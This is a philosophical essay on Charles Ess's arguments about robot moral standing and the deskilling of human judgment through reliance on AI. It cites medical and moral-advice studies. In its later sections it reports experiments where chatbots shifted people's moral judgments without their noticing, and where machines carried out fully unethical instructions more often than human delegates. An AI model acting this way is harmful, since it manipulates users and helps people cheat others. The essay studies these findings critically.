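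Ess's premise is therefore too strong as he states it. A weaker version, that current machines are probably not conscious, has wide expert support. That is reason to deny that any existing robot meets Ruddick's conditions, but it doesn't show that no robot ever will.

### The relational objection

The philosophers David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh (2026) argue that moral standing arises from relationships and not from fixed attributes. They think it is a mistake to start by choosing a property that matters, such as consciousness, and then decide how to treat a being by finding out whether it has that property. Their view is appealing partly for a practical reason, since nobody can look inside another being to check for consciousness. *Towards a social-relational approach* adds that relationships shape the people in them, so those who live with intelligent robots will not remain the same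 individuals.

If this is right, a robot could deserve moral consideration without being conscious. That would not make it a partner, because a partner has to give consideration as well as receive it. It would be too broad to define partners, as a relational thinker might, simply by how two parties live together, the way we define neighbours. Sullins mentions people who spent hours caring for Tamagotchis, which are electronic pets, and car enthusiasts who fall in love with their cars, but few of us would call either relationship a partnership.

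The relational view may also exclude people who should have moral standing. If standing came only from relationships, an enslaved woman whose society refused to recognise her would seem to have little claim on that society. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh can fairly answer that slaveholding societies often justified slavery by saying that their victims lacked the right properties. Still, she needs some ground for saying that her society is wrong, and Ess finds autonomy indispensable for this.

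### Care without autonomy

Ess has nevertheless moved some way towards the relational view. In *Online-Talk by Charles Ess* (2021), he acknowledged that his analysis of sex with robots assumed a view of human nature that included some form of humanism. In his later chapter for Loh and Loh, he confronts a danger in his own argument. If robots lack autonomy, the Kantian duty of respect does not protect them, and their users may treat them as slaves. He also shares the worry that sex robots, many of which cater to patriarchal fantasies, reinforce the habit of treating women as objects.

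Ess adds a "more than human" ethics of care, which he takes from a lecture by Christina Mörtberg of Linnaeus University. Mörtberg draws on Berenice Fisher and Joan Tronto, who defined care as everything people do to maintain, continue and repair their world, and on María Puig de la Bellacasa, who extended care to technology and nature. Ess combines this with the idea that everything in existence has some default goodness. On this view, people owe robots a minimum of respect and care "whether or not these devices approach some form of autonomy", and sex with a robot can count as good sex after all.

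Ess no longer requires autonomy for every kind of respect. This is a large concession to Gunkel and Coeckelbergh, who are right that a thing can matter morally without passing a test for inner properties. Ess has also changed what he means by "respect". To respect someone in the Kantian sense is to treat them as an equal who may refuse, whereas the respect Ess now asks for robots is closer to the care one might owe a river or an old violin.

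Default goodness also doesn't explain why a robot should deserve more than a washing machine. To explain that, Ess would probably have to appeal to how mistreating humanlike things affects the people who do it. Loh and Loh point out that Kant opposed cruelty to animals for this kind of reason, and that the robot ethicist Kate Darling makes a similar case for robot rights.

Ess does not concede that a robot could be a full partner. He still bases equality between people on autonomy and denies that complete sex with a machine is possible. These positions are compatible because care does not require equality. Parents, for example, owe a newborn care long before the child can respect anyone.

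## What do people lose when they hand judgment to machines?

The last step of Ess's argument concerns the user more than the machine. Virtues grow through practice, and delegating a task removes some of that practice. Without practice, a virtue weakens in people who have it and may never form in those who don't. Parents, for example, learn a good deal from looking after a newborn, and they might learn less if a machine did most of the work.

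### From care robots to "zombie" lovers

Ess takes this idea from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who pointed out in a 2011 paper that the debate about care robots had neglected what caring does for the caregiver. For example, a son who looks after his mother learns when to help her dress and when to let her struggle with the buttons. He also learns to be patient when she asks the same question for the tenth time. If a robot takes over, his mother may be just as comfortable, but he will not learn these things.

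Vallor thought care robots could help, since a robot that lifted the mother out of the bath might leave her son less exhausted and better able to care for her. In later work she borrowed the word "deskilling" from the sociology of work, where it described automation's effect on machinists, and applied it to moral skills. She thought technology could build these skills as well as erode them. In his chapter for Loh and Loh, Ess follows her in calling care "simple hard work", which is why people are tempted to offload it. He objects to handing it over entirely, which leaves room for sharing it with machines.

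In his 2016 abstract, Ess applied the same reasoning to sex robots. Loving is a virtue on his account, so it needs practice with someone who has desires of their own. He warned that having sex only with a zombie lover threatens to turn us into zombies too. He presumably means that such a person would act lovingly without the capacities that love requires, since neglecting a virtue doesn't literally make anyone lose consciousness. Even that seems too strong for someone who can still develop those capacities through relationships with friends, colleagues or children.

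### The 2025 essay

In a January 2025 essay for *Being Human in 2035*, a study of how AI might change human traits over the next decade, Ess extended the warning from lovers to nearly everyone. He distinguishes deskilling, in which people lose capacities they once had, from no-skilling, in which they never get the chance to acquire them. A judge who relies on software for ten years may become deskilled, while one who starts her career with it may never learn to judge alone. No-skilling is probably harder to reverse, since the older judge remembers what she used to do.

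Ess's first example is judges, a term he uses broadly to cover courts, sports referees, and civil servants who decide who qualifies for healthcare, education or compensation for an injury. He expects AI to replace more and more of them. He cites COMPAS, an American program that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend, as one of the well-documented failures that have caused needless suffering. But COMPAS is weak evidence of deskilling, because even if its predictions were bad, that doesn't show that the officials who used it became worse at judging.

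Ess gives the example of students who have ChatGPT summarise the book and write the essay. He counts interpretation as a form of judgment, so these students miss practice in judging as well as in writing. Many of them don't have the skill yet, so this is a case of no-skilling.

Ess argues that patience, courage and judgment are also civic virtues, which citizens need to take part in democratic life. He draws on Neil Postman's 1985 book *Amusing Ourselves to Death*, which argued that entertainment was crowding out serious politics. Like Postman, he finds Huxley's *Brave New World* a more telling warning than Orwell's surveillance state. People in Huxley's world don't suffer from being unfree, because they have forgotten what freedom was or never learned. Ess also worries about the "Dark Enlightenment", a movement he sees as opposed to Enlightenment values, and about plans to replace democracy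 with a "techno-monarchy" run by billionaires. In his worst case, most people live like medieval serfs, without rights or an education that teaches them to judge for themselves, while a select few keep the technology for their own development.

The students stop practicing judgment because ChatGPT is convenient, which could happen in a healthy democracy. The serfs lose the practice because their rulers take away their schools and rights, and rulers could do that without AI. These two kinds of loss might reinforce each other, since people who seldom exercise judgment may be easier to rule, but Ess doesn't argue for this link in detail.

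Ess also gives reasons for hope. Virtue ethics and the ethics of care have become more central to the philosophy of technology over the past twenty years. He and others are calling for a "New Enlightenment" that would restore democratic norms and liberal education, revised to reflect what people have learned in the past two centuries. A backlash against the worst abuses may also help. His forecast holds only if the AI bubble doesn't burst within a year or two, and he very much hopes he is wrong. Still, he finds it very difficult to see how anyone can prevent the darkest possibilities in the long run.

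### Why a better machine could make things worse

Kierkegaard's schoolboys missed out on practice because they had the correct answers, and people could likewise lose practice in judging if they rely on a machine that judges well. They might lose more practice with a good machine than with a poor one. If a sentencing program were fairer than any human judge, courts would have more reason to use it, and judges would get less practice. A poor program might keep judges alert, because they would have to catch its mistakes.

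Aristotle's account of virtue leads to the same conclusion. People become generous by deciding, again and again, how much to give and to whom. Someone who gets a letter from a police charity has to consider whether the appeal is honest, which bills are due and what other causes need the money. An algorithm might weigh all this very well, but people who let it decide for them would not become generous by donating.

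Rules can take over judgment without any computer. The psychologist Barry Schwartz and the political scientist Kenneth Sharpe tell the story of Lois Forer, a Pennsylvania judge. A man who had lost his job panicked about feeding his family and robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun. Forer sentenced him to eleven months, less than the minimum, and let him out during the day to work. The prosecution appealed, and a higher court insisted on the minimum. Forer imposed it and then resigned because she still had her judgment but could no longer use it. The risk is greater for her successors, who might never get to use theirs.

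The hardest objection is that if a program really is fairer, it seems wrong to give defendants worse sentences so that judges can stay in practice. I think this objection succeeds wherever one person's practice would harm others. It leaves Ess with the more modest claim that losing judgment is still bad even when delegation is worth it. Limiting that loss also matters in practice, because someone still has to decide what counts as a fair sentence and notice when the program gets it wrong.

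People don't always defer to a better machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which physicians worked through diagnostic cases with or without GPT-4. Those with access scored 76%, those without scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%, so the physicians evidently didn't just adopt its answers. But the trial used written cases, and habits may change once a tool becomes routine.

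### Evidence from technical work

The most direct evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. In late 2021, four centres in Poland introduced an AI tool that helps doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction and the three months after.

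The study, as described by Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, covered 1,443 colonoscopies, 795 before the tool arrived and 648 after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience. They found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before and 22.4% after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

That is a large drop for such experienced doctors, but the study cannot show that the tool caused it. The two groups of patients differed, and although the drop remained after statistical adjustment, they may also have differed in ways that nobody measured. The researchers didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find. The average number of adenomas per examination fell too, but not significantly, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. Three months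 also seems a short time to lose a skill built over decades. The doctors may instead have become less attentive, and Zhou cites an eye-tracking study in which viewers' eyes travelled less when a similar tool was on.

This is the only one of the nine main studies Sánchez appraises that measures unassisted skill after exposure to AI. He classes findings from a single study as signals, which suggest a hypothesis but don't confirm it. He also cites a trial in which a detection tool raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, so patients may gain overall as long as the tool stays on.

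Other evidence is less direct. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed people's use of AI for problem-solving over three waves. The share who regarded AI as normal for regular work rose from 19.0% to 65.2%. By the third wave, confidence in solving complex problems alone was 63.6%. Lower confidence would not necessarily mean lower ability, since people may only have become more realistic. Scientific American reports a survey in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians in the US worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, though the survey does not establish whether that fear is justified.

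### Does moral skill fade in the same way?

Moral judgment, like colonoscopy, depends partly on noticing things. A doctor has to spot a small growth, and a considerate manager has to notice that a colleague has gone quiet. If a machine did the noticing, both might stop looking so carefully.

Moral judgment is much harder to stop practising than a medical skill. A doctor who stops searching for adenomas at work will not search for them at home, but a judge who leaves sentencing to software still needs moral judgment to deal with her children, her neighbours and her own temper. Delegating one kind of moral decision might therefore do little harm to a person's judgment in general. It could still weaken the judgment needed for sentencing, which develops through long acquaintance with defendants and their circumstances.

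Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people can't forget phronesis as they can forget other things they know. This seems to count against Ess's claim about deskilling, though not against his claim about no-skilling, since nobody can forget what they never learned. But Aristotle thinks virtues last because good people exercise them continuously. If machines interrupted that exercise, his reason would no longer hold.

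No study seems to have settled the question by tracking people's unassisted moral judgment over months or years of delegation. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that the work on moral deskilling consists mainly of conceptual and narrative reviews. A good test would compare people who delegate many moral decisions with similar people who delegate few, and regularly give both groups unfamiliar cases to judge without help.

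### Experiments on moral advice

Researchers have mostly measured whether chatbots influence moral judgments. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* describes an experiment in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether to sacrifice one person to save five. They asked in December 2022, two weeks after its release. Its answers sometimes favored the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it, although the questions differed only in wording. The researchers then gave these answers to people facing a version of the trolley problem, and the advice swayed them.

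The later experiment *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that the advice influenced people even when it came without reasons. This is closer to Ess's worry, since people who follow unexplained advice are not weighing arguments. But they may treat human experts much the same way. In two studies with 1,925 people, Ikeda's *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (2024) found that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as expert advice. Some decisions were hard to sway with either, particularly those based on negative emotions.

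Two experiments from 2026 tested whether the influence lasts. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people judge 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, the participants discussed the same dilemmas with a chatbot that argued either from moral rules or from the best overall consequences. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again. Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued for, and both effects were still clear at the end, although that of the rules chatbot had faded somewhat.

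However, neither chatbot significantly weakened the other inclination. People who had talked to the rule-based chatbot cared more about rules but still cared about consequences roughly as much as before. This hardly seems like a lost skill, and a good ethics seminar might have a similar effect.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, raise a more serious concern, that a chatbot can shift people's moral judgments for weeks. Fifty-three people rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for lower ratings where theirs were high and higher ratings where theirs were low, whatever the merits of the case. The high ratings fell on average from 7.5 to 7.0, and were at 6.8 about two weeks later. The low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7, though only 26 people had given low enough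 ratings to be included.

Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway. The comparison cases are a poor check on this because they started near the middle, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, which suggests that they didn't notice its influence. If so, the experiment shows a weakness in people's judgment, but one that may have existed before they used a chatbot.

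Delegation can also make people behave worse even when they lose no skill. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) describes experiments in which people asked for more dishonesty when they could give a machine a general goal than when they had to dictate each action. The machines also carried out fully unethical instructions more often than human delegates did. The people giving the instructions presumably knew that cheating was wrong, but setting a vague goal let them distance themselves from it.

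### Could machines make people wiser?

Delegation might also free people for harder judgments. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* describes a possible future where AI gathers and summarises information while physicians focus on complex cases and talking to patients. It also describes "never-skilling", its term for something close to no-skilling, in which trainees skip the struggle of reaching a diagnosis themselves. Both could happen in the same hospital, saving senior doctors time while depriving junior doctors of training.

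In his chapter for Loh and Loh, Ess says that people develop patience and perseverance over a lifetime and refine their judgment by learning from mistakes. If so, juniors can't skip the easy cases and start with the hard ones. His paper *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) adds that even experienced people may always delegate the same task first and so lose that skill. It finds no sure way to prevent this, because the system that frees up the most judgment is often the one people should use. It recommends that they at least watch for the decline in themselves.

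AI might also train judgment directly. Gabriels and Volkman (2025), in *Living well in extended reality*, argue that virtual reality and AI assistants can help students develop practical wisdom. A student could, for instance, practise breaking bad news to a simulated patient, do it badly and try again without hurting anyone. Gabriels and Volkman insist on "Socratic humility", meaning that students should treat no single interaction as an oracle and must do the judging themselves.

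Ess has little reason to object to this, since his relational view of autonomy leaves room for such help. Even the schoolboys who copied answers from the back of the book could have used those answers to check their work. The proposal still needs evidence that what students learn in simulations carries over to real life, where mistakes hurt people. It also depends on students choosing the assistant that questions them when another will give them the answer.

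The remaining reply is that people have lost skills before without becoming worse. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, points out that gunpowder and printing put archers and scribes out of work, yet society progressed. Ess makes this reply harder to answer by defining virtue so broadly that knitting and driving count. If every lost skill is a lost virtue, history is full of such losses, and most seem bearable.

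Ess's better answer is that phronesis, or practical judgment, differs from archery because people use it to decide which other skills are worth keeping. A society that gives up practical judgment may no longer be able to consider properly whether that was wise, as it still could after giving up archery. Ess refers to Huxley to make the same point.

Ess says less about what to do about deskilling. In his chapter for Loh and Loh, he writes that a "heightened commitment to care" can resolve the problem, a much more hopeful view than in his 2025 essay. But by his own account, commitment is not enough, because care improves only with practice. A son who lets a robot lift his mother would still have to do some of the caring himself, including some of the parts he would rather give away.
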